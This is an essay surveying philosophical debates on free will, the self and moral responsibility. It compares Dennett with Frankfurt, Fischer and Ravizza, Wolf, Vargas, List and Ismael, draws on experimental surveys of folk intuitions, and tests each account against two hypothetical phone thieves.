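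According to one theory, a word stands for whatever fits enough of the beliefs people associate with it, so "phlogiston" stood for nothing. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed another theory, in which a word can stand for whatever its users were in contact with when they began using it, even if most of their beliefs about that thing were wrong. In this theory, people who thought water was an element were still talking about H₂O.

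People can apply a word to real things and still be wrong that what it names exists. Seventeenth-century villagers pointed at particular women and called them witches. The women were real, but we say that there were no witches, because magic powers were too important to the idea of a witch. People used to call whales fish, but when whales turned out to be mammals, everyone agreed that there were still whales.

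Someone who believes in free will might hold that a person who acts freely

- thinks about what to do, and that her thinking makes a difference;
- would act differently if she had a good enough reason;
- is not under anybody else's control;
- could have done otherwise with the past exactly as it was;
- deserves praise or blame whether or not it does any good.

Dennett keeps the first three beliefs and replaces the last two. The number he keeps doesn't settle whether free will exists, since a village "witch" also fitted most of what her neighbours believed about her. If undetermined choice or basic desert is as essential to free will as magic is to witches, Harris and Caruso are right that free will doesn't exist. If believing in them is more like believing that whales are fish, a mistake about something real, Dennett is right. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in *Bound* (2015) that usage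 doesn't settle which theory of reference applies, so "free will exists" can be true in one conversation and false in another.

Dennett's revision of the self looks less like explaining it away. He drops the belief that a self is an indivisible thing inside the head, but keeps the belief that it lasts, acts and can answer for what it did. People also regularly encounter the patterns he calls selves when they meet one another. But someone who has always meant an immortal soul by "self" can fairly object that Dennett is describing something else.

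The charge of explaining away is most damaging when applied to consciousness. Strawson (2019), in *A hundred years of consciousness*, says that Dennett and others "looking-glass" the word, using it in a way that excludes what it means. If the felt quality of pain is the main thing people mean by consciousness, then saying that consciousness exists without it is a little like saying that witches exist but have no magic.

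### Asking people what they mean

Harris says that compatibilists defend a freedom other than the one most people think they have. Researchers have tested this claim about what most people think. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2005) described to participants a computer that can deduce the whole future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. Before a man named Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank, and he does. Most participants said that he robbed it of his own free will (76 per cent) and that he was morally responsible (83 per cent). Results were similar when he rescued a child or went jogging. Dennett cited this work as a sign that Harris had guessed wrong.

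Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked a different question and got a different answer. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything, including human decisions, and Universe B, in which earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90 per cent of participants said that our universe is more like B. They asked one group whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and about 85 per cent said no. Another group read about a particular man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside to be with his secretary, and most held him fully responsible.

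| Who is being judged, in a world where determinism is true | Share of participants who thought they were (or could be) responsible |
|---|---|
| Anybody at all | about 15% |
| A man who cheats on his taxes | 23% |
| A man who rapes a stranger | 64% |
| A man who kills his family | 72% |
| Jeremy, who robs a bank | 83% |

Nichols and Knobe suspected that people hold an incompatibilist theory but misapply it when a crime upsets them. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* describes this as a "performance error" and says the debate continues. Jerry Coyne's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) also takes the general question as the better guide. The tax cheat case supports this view, but Jeremy's jogging counts against it, since the jogging can't have upset anybody. Adam Feltz and Florian Cova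 also found that emotion made little difference when they combined the available studies in 2014.

Harris thinks many participants didn't grasp what determinism is, and points out that Nahmias and his co-authors worried about this themselves. In 2017 David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Nichols reported that people who read about perfect predictions from brain scans tend to assume that the choices in the story are still undetermined, so their compatibilist answers may not be about determinism at all. Incompatibilist answers have the same weakness. Dylan Murray and Nahmias found that people who say determinism rules out responsibility often take it to mean that what a person wants and decides has no effect on what she does, which is fatalism, a view Dennett firmly rejects.

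Surveys in other countries haven't produced a single ordinary view either. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) put the general question to students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia, and in each place most of them gave the incompatibilist answer. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) gave particular cases to 5,268 people in twenty countries. On the whole they blamed a wrongdoer even if he couldn't have done otherwise or wasn't the ultimate source of his act. Being the source mattered more to Americans, Europeans and people in the Middle East than to people in Asia. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that determinism rules out free will, which is some support for Harris's view.

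Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues (2021) asked whether the concept of free will is the same everywhere. They compared the English phrase "free will" with its nearest equivalents in Lithuanian, Chinese, Hindi and Mongolian, and concluded that only the Lithuanian one expresses the same idea. They also calculated that 91 per cent of participants in earlier research on belief in free will came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

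People's theories about free will may not matter much when they decide whom to blame. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that people's moral judgements depended on how far they thought the particular person was able to choose, and that their general beliefs about whether free will exists had no effect. This fits Dennett's account, because he keeps the ability to choose from the old idea of free will. He has corrected what some people in these surveys believe about free will, but others mean something different by the term.

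### Who is being fooled?

Mary Midgley returned to the argument in her nineties with *Are You an Illusion?* (2014). One of her main targets was Francis Crick, who had written that people are no more than the behaviour of a vast assembly of nerve cells. Midgley objected that an illusion needs someone to be deceived, so if there is no self, nobody can have the illusion of being one.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that nobody is there at all. But a mirage can deceive a traveller because the traveller exists and only the lake is missing. Likewise, a human being can exist and falsely believe that she contains an inner controller. That would be a contradiction only if having a false belief required an inner controller. Dennett thought it did not, since he was happy to attribute mistaken beliefs to a chess computer. He also denied that the self was an illusion. Blackmore does call it one,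 but she can give the same answer as long as she means the inner controller and accepts that Benjamin, the human being, exists.

A subtler version of the objection is that if interpreters posit selves, it seems the interpreters must exist first, and they look like selves. Dennett can answer that the pattern in a person's conduct would be there even if nobody had found it.

Galen Strawson's version is harder to answer. Someone under hypnosis might seem to feel intense pain although nothing has injured her. Strawson says that she really is in pain, because seeming to feel pain *is* being in pain. So anyone who calls experience an illusion has already admitted that it exists.

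Dennett replied that the illusion is our impression of being directly acquainted with some fundamental properties of our experiences, not conscious experience as a whole. Keith Frankish and other philosophers who call themselves illusionists have developed this answer. They accept that the hypnotised woman really is in a terrible state, which fills her attention, makes her cry out and makes her desperate for it to stop. The illusion, they say, is her further belief that the state has a private, indescribable quality beyond these effects. A brain can represent itself as having such a quality without having it, just as a map can show a bridge that does not exist.

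This is consistent, so illusionists don't presuppose what they deny. Strawson can still say that what they deny is what he meant by pain. But then he is again accusing them of changing the subject, and he can't prove that by pointing out a contradiction.

Those who deny free will face a similar charge. Harris reports that the most common objection he hears is that it makes no sense to write books or try to convince anyone if nobody is free to change their mind. He is right to reject it. An argument can change a reader's mind by helping to cause what she thinks next, even though she doesn't choose to find it convincing. Harris gives the example of learning Mandarin. Lessons, a tutor and trips to China would cause him to speak it, whether or not determinism is true. The objection has even less force against Dennett, who says that people have free will.

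Dawkins can deny basic desert without contradicting himself. He comes closer to contradicting himself if he meant literally that intentional agents are a fiction and that people will outgrow it. To outgrow a fiction, people must have beliefs, compare them with the evidence and give up the false ones, which is most of what it takes to be an intentional agent.

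## Other compatibilist accounts of agency

Two men each steal a phone from a café table. The first is addicted to heroin and will sell the phone to buy some. He hates the addiction, has often tried to stop, and feels sick about stealing. He would wait if a police officer walked in, but learning that the phone's owner was poor would not stop him. The second man has no such craving. He considers the theft while he finishes his coffee, knows that stealing is wrong, and decides that he would like the money. He would leave the phone alone if he recognised its owner as a friend.

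Most people would blame the second man more. Dennett can explain this by saying that the second man responds to more kinds of reason. Other compatibilists explain it differently, and some of their explanations seem to require more of a self than a centre of narrative gravity can provide.

### Resentment

Dennett starts with what an agent can do, whereas P. F. Strawson starts with how people feel about one another. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), Strawson observes that someone treading on your hand may hurt just as much whether he does it by accident or out of contempt, but the contempt makes you resent him in a way that the accident doesn't. He calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to other people's good will, ill will or indifference. Guilt and indignation on somebody else's behalf are related attitudes. On his view,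 holding people responsible means making demands on them and being prone to these attitudes when they ignore the demands.

P. F. Strawson distinguished two ways in which we stop resenting someone. Pleas such as "He was pushed" or "He didn't know" show that the injury did not come from ill will, and we go on treating the person as a responsible adult. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child" or "That's purely compulsive behaviour", change how we see the person. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and try to manage, treat or train him instead of quarrelling with him.

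Determinism doesn't justify either response to everybody, because it doesn't imply that all injuries are accidents and can't imply that everyone is abnormal. P. F. Strawson thought it practically inconceivable that believing in determinism would make us take the objective attitude all the time, because we would lose human relationships as we know them. If we could choose whether to do so, he said, the sensible way to decide would be by what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant.

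Dawkins's admission that he would probably go on blaming people fits this account. But an attitude could be unfair even if it is unavoidable. Sceptics also do not have to choose between resentment and cold management. Pereboom recommends moral protest without resentment, which still addresses the wrongdoer as somebody who can listen.

The hardest case for P. F. Strawson is a wrongdoer who had a terrible childhood. Strawson accepted that we tend to resent people less when we see them as "peculiarly unfortunate" in the circumstances that formed them. But if they are excused because they didn't choose their childhood, the same excuse applies to everyone, since nobody chooses theirs. To avoid this, Strawson needs to say that a bad childhood excuses people only when it has damaged their capacity for ordinary relationships.

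P. F. Strawson also criticised compatibilists who defend blame only by pointing out that it regulates behaviour. He thought this was true but left out what blame expresses. The criticism applies to Dennett's habit of justifying punishment by its results. It also shows that Strawson's account requires a self who can accept a demand and feel guilty about what he did last week. Dennett's self lasts long enough for that. But a prison governor could interpret a prisoner's beliefs and desires very well solely to control him, so we can find a self in Dennett's sense by interpreting someone without necessarily treating him as responsible.

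### Jones and Black

People often try to escape blame by saying they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this excuse with the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Incompatibilists often combine this principle with the consequence argument to conclude that determinism rules out responsibility.

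The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. He first imagined a man called Jones who has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, we excuse him. If he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part, we don't excuse him, even though the threat would have made him do it anyway.

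An opponent could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. So Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black, who can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against what Black wants, Black will use hypnosis or manipulate Jones's brain to change the decision. Jones decides to do what Black wants for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

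*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, that Jones had a small alternative after all. Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given a different sign. That alternative seems too small to make him responsible, especially if the sign is an involuntary facial twitch, as in Frankfurt's own version. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* is also compatibilist, but it holds that people who give up the principle because of such stories have been persuaded by a bad argument. One can certainly describe Jones as keeping his ability to decide otherwise, since Black never touched him, just as a good swimmer can still swim even if a lifeguard is ready to stop her at the water's edge.

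The example shows that lacking an alternative is a poor excuse if it had nothing to do with why someone acted. But Black plays no part in causing the act, whereas if determinism is true, the causes that left the calm thief with one possible future also made him take the phone. Frankfurt saw this difficulty and proposed that we excuse people who acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise, but not people who were also doing what they really wanted to do. He then had to explain what it means to really want something.

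### Wanting to want

Frankfurt's explanation, published two years later, was that people have desires about their own desires. The addicted thief wants heroin, but he also wants not to be moved by this desire. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he has sided against, and in that sense he acts against his will. A "willing addict" has an equally irresistible craving but is delighted with it and would renew it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict could be responsible for taking the drug, even though the addict is not free to have a different will.

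Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that control and self-expression usually go together, but not in Frankfurt's two cases. Neither addict controls what he does, but only the willing addict expresses himself in doing it. Sripada defends Frankfurt's verdict that the willing addict is responsible and the unwilling one is not.

On this account, the calm thief is responsible if he is content to act on his wish for money. Thinking before he acted isn't enough, because Frankfurt's "wanton" may also reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

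One objection is that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the whole person. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises, but many addicts are not decisive. Sripada holds people responsible for acting on what they care about. McConnell objects, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, that in practice this means blaming people for relapses while they are struggling to recover, since a man might hate heroin and still care about the friends he takes it with.

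Dennett's account of the self can help us decide which side the addicted thief is on. We can look for the best interpretation of his life, and his repeated attempts to quit count for more than anything he says in one bad hour. If no interpretation is clearly best, there may be no fact about which desire is really his. Dennett could accept that more easily than Frankfurt, whose account requires the man to have taken a side.

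### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer, who criticised Dennett for not dealing with the fixed past, has a theory on which people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. He and Mark Ravizza set it out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They imagine a learner in a car with dual controls who turns right. Her instructor would have made the car turn right if she had tried to do anything else. She could not have made it go elsewhere, but she still steered it. They call this guidance control, and think it is the kind of control that responsibility requires.

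The person must act from a process, which they call a mechanism, that meets two conditions.

1. It responds to reasons. The person recognises reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of them are moral reasons. There is also at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism would lead him to act differently because he had good reason to.
2. It is his own. He has come to see himself, on the basis of evidence, as someone whose choices affect the world and who is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment.

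The second condition is meant to exclude people whose way of thinking somebody else has secretly installed. The first condition is surprisingly easy to meet. The addicted thief understands why he shouldn't steal and would wait if a police officer came in, so he may well count as responsible. Alfred Mele illustrated this problem with a man whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years. He would miss his daughter's wedding next door, but he would run out if the house caught fire. It seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding because of what he would do in a fire.

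Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a fire, or a police officer, might trigger a different mechanism. But then they need a way to tell mechanisms apart that doesn't depend on whom we already want to excuse. Dennett avoids this problem by treating responsiveness as a matter of degree.

The ownership condition also has an odd result. Suppose the calm thief has read several books by free will sceptics and sincerely believes that nobody is a fair target for resentment. Under the ownership condition, that belief seems to exempt him from responsibility. Dennett's account of the self can supply a history of how a person came to view himself, but it would be strange if anyone could avoid blame by editing that history.

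The American philosopher Susan Wolf thought that acting on desires one endorses was not enough for responsibility, because the endorsement itself might be warped. Her example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father and later has people tortured on a whim. He does what he wants, and he wants to have these desires. Wolf (1987) argues in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* that he is still not responsible because he isn't sane, by which she means that he can't understand the difference between right and wrong.

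This also gives Wolf an answer to Galen Strawson's Basic Argument. Nobody creates their own character, but a sane person can notice some of its flaws and try to change them, and Wolf thinks this is the power we should care about.

In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf described responsibility as the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. People are therefore responsible for doing wrong only if they could have done right, but they can be responsible for doing right for the right reasons even if they couldn't have done wrong. On this view, a woman who returns a lost wallet deserves praise because she saw the right reasons and acted on them, even if her parents were so scrupulous that keeping the money never crossed her mind.

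JoJo's innocence, which many readers find obvious, may not be obvious to most people. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker asked people about him and found that their judgements did not support Wolf's claim. Wolf could reply that people were judging how wicked JoJo is, which is a separate question from whether he could have seen that he was wicked.

JoJo's case is also a problem for anyone who bases responsibility on a life story. His story has a clear hero and a consistent theme, so he has a well-defined centre of narrative gravity. But he lacks moral understanding, which Dennett has to add as a separate condition.

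### Revising the concept and changing the level

Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), agrees with incompatibilists that many people's idea of free will includes powers we probably don't have. He thinks we should admit this and replace that idea with a better one. Dennett also revises the ordinary concept, but he more often presents the result as the only freedom that was ever worth wanting.

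Vargas thinks that blame is justified if practising it makes people better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them, and that a person is responsible if he can do this well enough in the circumstances. Someone who is honest in an office may be much less able to act well in a riot. Vargas would therefore ask how much the addicted thief's craving in that café reduced his ability to respond to the owner's interests.

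Vargas's justification of blame would fail if blame in general made people defensive and no more considerate. He can still defend a particular penalty that does no good, as with the free kick in football, because it belongs to a useful practice. Pereboom directs his objection about mere incentives at Vargas as well as Dennett. Vargas needs only a self that can learn from being held responsible, and the self Dennett describes seems good enough for that.

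In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), Christian List says that free will requires intentional agency, a choice between real alternatives, and control over one's actions. He thinks people have all three even if physics is deterministic.

His argument depends on describing one situation at two levels. Suppose the calm thief is wondering whether to take the phone. His brain could be in physical state *a* or in the slightly different state *b*, and either would amount to the same state of mind. If determinism is true, *a* leads only to his taking the phone and *b* leads only to his leaving it. His state of mind is therefore compatible with both futures, even though each physical state allows only one. List argues that questions about agents should be answered by describing states of mind, because the concept of an agent isn't part of physics, and in our best theories of human behaviour, people choose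 among options.

An incompatibilist will reply that the man's brain was in fact in state *a*, so he was going to take the phone. List says this mixes the two levels. But a tossed coin can also have two possible futures when we describe it without the physical details. List can say the coin isn't free because it has no intentions. It is harder to explain how the man controls which alternative happens, when that depends on whether his brain was in state *a* or *b* and he had no say in that. Kane's account of the businesswoman's undetermined effort had the same problem.

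List also differs from Dennett in keeping the person's state of mind fixed and varying only the physical details beneath it. Dennett's test for "could have done otherwise" lets the person's thoughts vary a little. If the addicted thief's craving would have led him to steal in every case, he had no alternative in List's sense. The same seems to follow for somebody too honest to steal, which is awkward if we want to say that she acts freely. But List can use Dennett's account of the self, because he too thinks that patterns described at a higher level can be real.

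In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Frank Martela applied Dennett's and List's criteria to agents built on language models, including one that plays *Minecraft*. He concluded that they have "functional free will", which leaves open whether they are conscious or deserve blame.

### The ship and the termites

Most of these accounts assume that a person's view of himself can affect what he does. In *Saving the Baby* (2006), the philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that the self as Dennett describes it can't do this. She agrees with him that there is no Cartesian Theatre and no "brain pearl" (a small precious thing inside the head that is the self), but she thinks he was wrong to reject the self along with them.

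She bases her criticism on a passage in which Dennett and Humphrey compare the mind to a termite colony. The colony builds mounds and organises raids as if it had a plan, though each termite is only doing its own work. If the mind works like this, then separate systems in the brain produce our behaviour, and another system produces a story about an "I" who is in charge. The story would be a by-product of the brain's activity, and it would be a mistake to think that it causes the behaviour.

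Ismael contrasts the colony with a ship that steers by a map. The ship works in a cycle:

1. The crew take sightings and instrument readings, and a computer turns them into a position.
2. The computer marks the ship's position on a map of the surrounding waters.
3. It compares the position with the destination, considers different routes and chooses a course.
4. The crew carry out the order, the ship moves, and they take new readings.

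The crew could be automatons with no idea where the ship is, and nobody has to look at the map. So the ship has no inner captain. But unlike a termite colony, it does have something that brings all the information together and guides its movements.

In a colony, information passes from separate sensors to separate movements without going through a common map. Ismael thinks Dennett's model of the mind falls awkwardly between the colony and the ship. In this model, the brain makes a map, places itself on it and reasons about what to do, but the result affects only what the person says, while other systems move the body. She calls the map an "idle wheel" and doubts that evolution would have produced something that uses so many resources if it did nothing.

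Dennett could answer that a story told to other people is useful even if it doesn't guide the teller's actions, just as a company's press office may be worth its cost even if it has no influence on the factory. But a person who says reassuring things and doesn't act on them will soon lose the benefit of saying them. If the woman who returned the wallet promises to help a friend move house on Saturday, the promise has to affect what she does that day.

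A map also lets a system respond differently to the same signal. A ship with a lighthouse straight ahead may need to turn left if it is bound for one port and right if it is bound for another. According to Ismael, people's maps include their past and their plans as well as their surroundings. This explains why we keep elaborate records of our own lives. Without these records, we couldn't make commitments or carry out a long project in stages.

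She describes three kinds of unity such a system can achieve. The first comes from fitting information together, as a detective does when one witness has lost a glove and another has found one. The second comes from speaking with one voice. Judges on the US Supreme Court disagree, but after they vote, the court has an opinion that belongs to no single judge. The third comes when the parts act on what the voice has decided. She thinks looking for a self in the brain is like looking along the bench for an extra judge who makes the court's decisions.

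A court's announcement can also make itself true, since the court hasn't ruled until it says so. Ismael thinks people do something similar when they attribute thoughts to themselves. This works well for decisions, as in Velleman's example of the robot that goes to the library because it said it would, but less well for motives. A court can't make itself impartial by announcing that it was, and the volunteers who defended photographs they hadn't chosen did not make their explanations true by giving them.

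But such mistakes don't show that the map has no effect on what we do. Ismael compares our records of our past reasoning to the reports that companies write for shareholders, which may be more useful for deciding whether to repeat a policy than for finding out how it came about. These records could be unreliable even if the map guides our actions. There is also some evidence that people's plans affect what they do. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found that people who had planned when, where and how to act were considerably more likely to achieve their goals. These results count against the view that the map has no effect, but they don't show that the brain has only one map.

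Ismael compares the map to the chief executive of a large bureaucracy that mostly runs itself. She also admits that Dennett often gives the self-model a larger role than the comparison with termites suggests. In *Consciousness Explained* he describes how people strengthen their resolve by reminding themselves of their plans, and she reports that he even called the machinery behind the inner monologue the "control center". She found his statements hard to reconcile. In 2016 Dennett still described the self as an artefact of our efforts to make sense of people by "postulating a single central source of meaning, intention, and understanding". A year later he said he had not yet studied her work on causation but thought it was "along congenial lines".

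The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a self from a self-model. A ship's centre of gravity is an abstractum and doesn't steer the ship, but the map its computer uses is concrete and affects where the ship goes. If people have a self-model like this map, it is an illatum, and scientists could find evidence for or against it in the brain. Dennett can keep his claim that the self is an abstraction and add that a real self-model helps produce the pattern.

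Dennett needs to add it, because the abilities he calls free will include questioning one's desires and planning around them. A centre of narrative gravity helps other people predict someone with these abilities, but it doesn't explain how that person exercises them. Ismael's criticism therefore succeeds against the comparison with termites, and Dennett's own account of free will gives him a reason to accept the criticism.

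Ismael doesn't identify the self with the machinery that makes the map, just as nobody would identify "we, the people" with the ballot boxes. She thinks it matters little whether we say that selves exist. Her later work *On Being Someone* suggests that people who are troubled that neuroscientists find no "indivisible nugget of selfhood" are confused about what kind of thing a self is.

### Verdicts on the two thieves

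The case of the phone thieves shows where the accounts disagree. Ismael's paper is about agency rather than blame, so the verdict in her row is only about how far each man governed himself.

| Account | The addicted thief | The calm thief |
|---|---|---|
| P. F. Strawson | Partly excused, because we see compulsive behaviour as something to treat | Responsible, because he showed indifference to the owner |
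| Frankfurt | Not responsible, if he acted on a desire he had taken sides against | Responsible, if he was content to act on his wish for money |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Probably responsible, because he would have responded to a police officer | Responsible, because he responds to many reasons and the mechanism is his own |
| Wolf | Not responsible, if he saw the right reasons but couldn't act on them | Responsible, because he could have seen and done what was right |
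| Vargas | Less responsible, because the craving made him less able to respond to moral considerations | Responsible, because nothing in the situation reduced that ability |
| List | Not free, if his state of mind left only one possible act | Free, if his state of mind left both acts possible |
| Ismael | Governed himself only partly, because his craving overrode the plans in his self-model | Governed himself, because his deliberation led to the theft |
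| Dennett | Less responsible, because threats could influence him but many other reasons couldn't | Responsible, because he understood the rules and could have responded to a good reason |

The accounts give broadly similar verdicts on the calm thief, though Frankfurt's and List's depend on his state of mind. A sceptic would not be impressed by this agreement, because Pereboom designed his manipulated murderer to satisfy both Frankfurt's condition and the condition about reasons.

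The verdicts on the addicted thief depend partly on what his addiction compelled him to do. Burdman, in *Two Problems About Moral Responsibility in The Context of Addiction*, asks whether addiction can excuse the further harms that follow from a decision to use drugs. The thief may have been unable to resist heroin but able to choose how to pay for it. If he could have sold his own phone, or asked his brother for money, then his craving doesn't fully explain why he robbed a stranger. Frankfurt would have to ask whether he had taken sides against stealing as well as against heroin, and Wolf would ask whether he could have acted on the reasons he saw for leaving the phone. Ismael's comparison raises the same issue, because even if the thief's craving set his goal, he must have used his map to find the phone and get out of the café.
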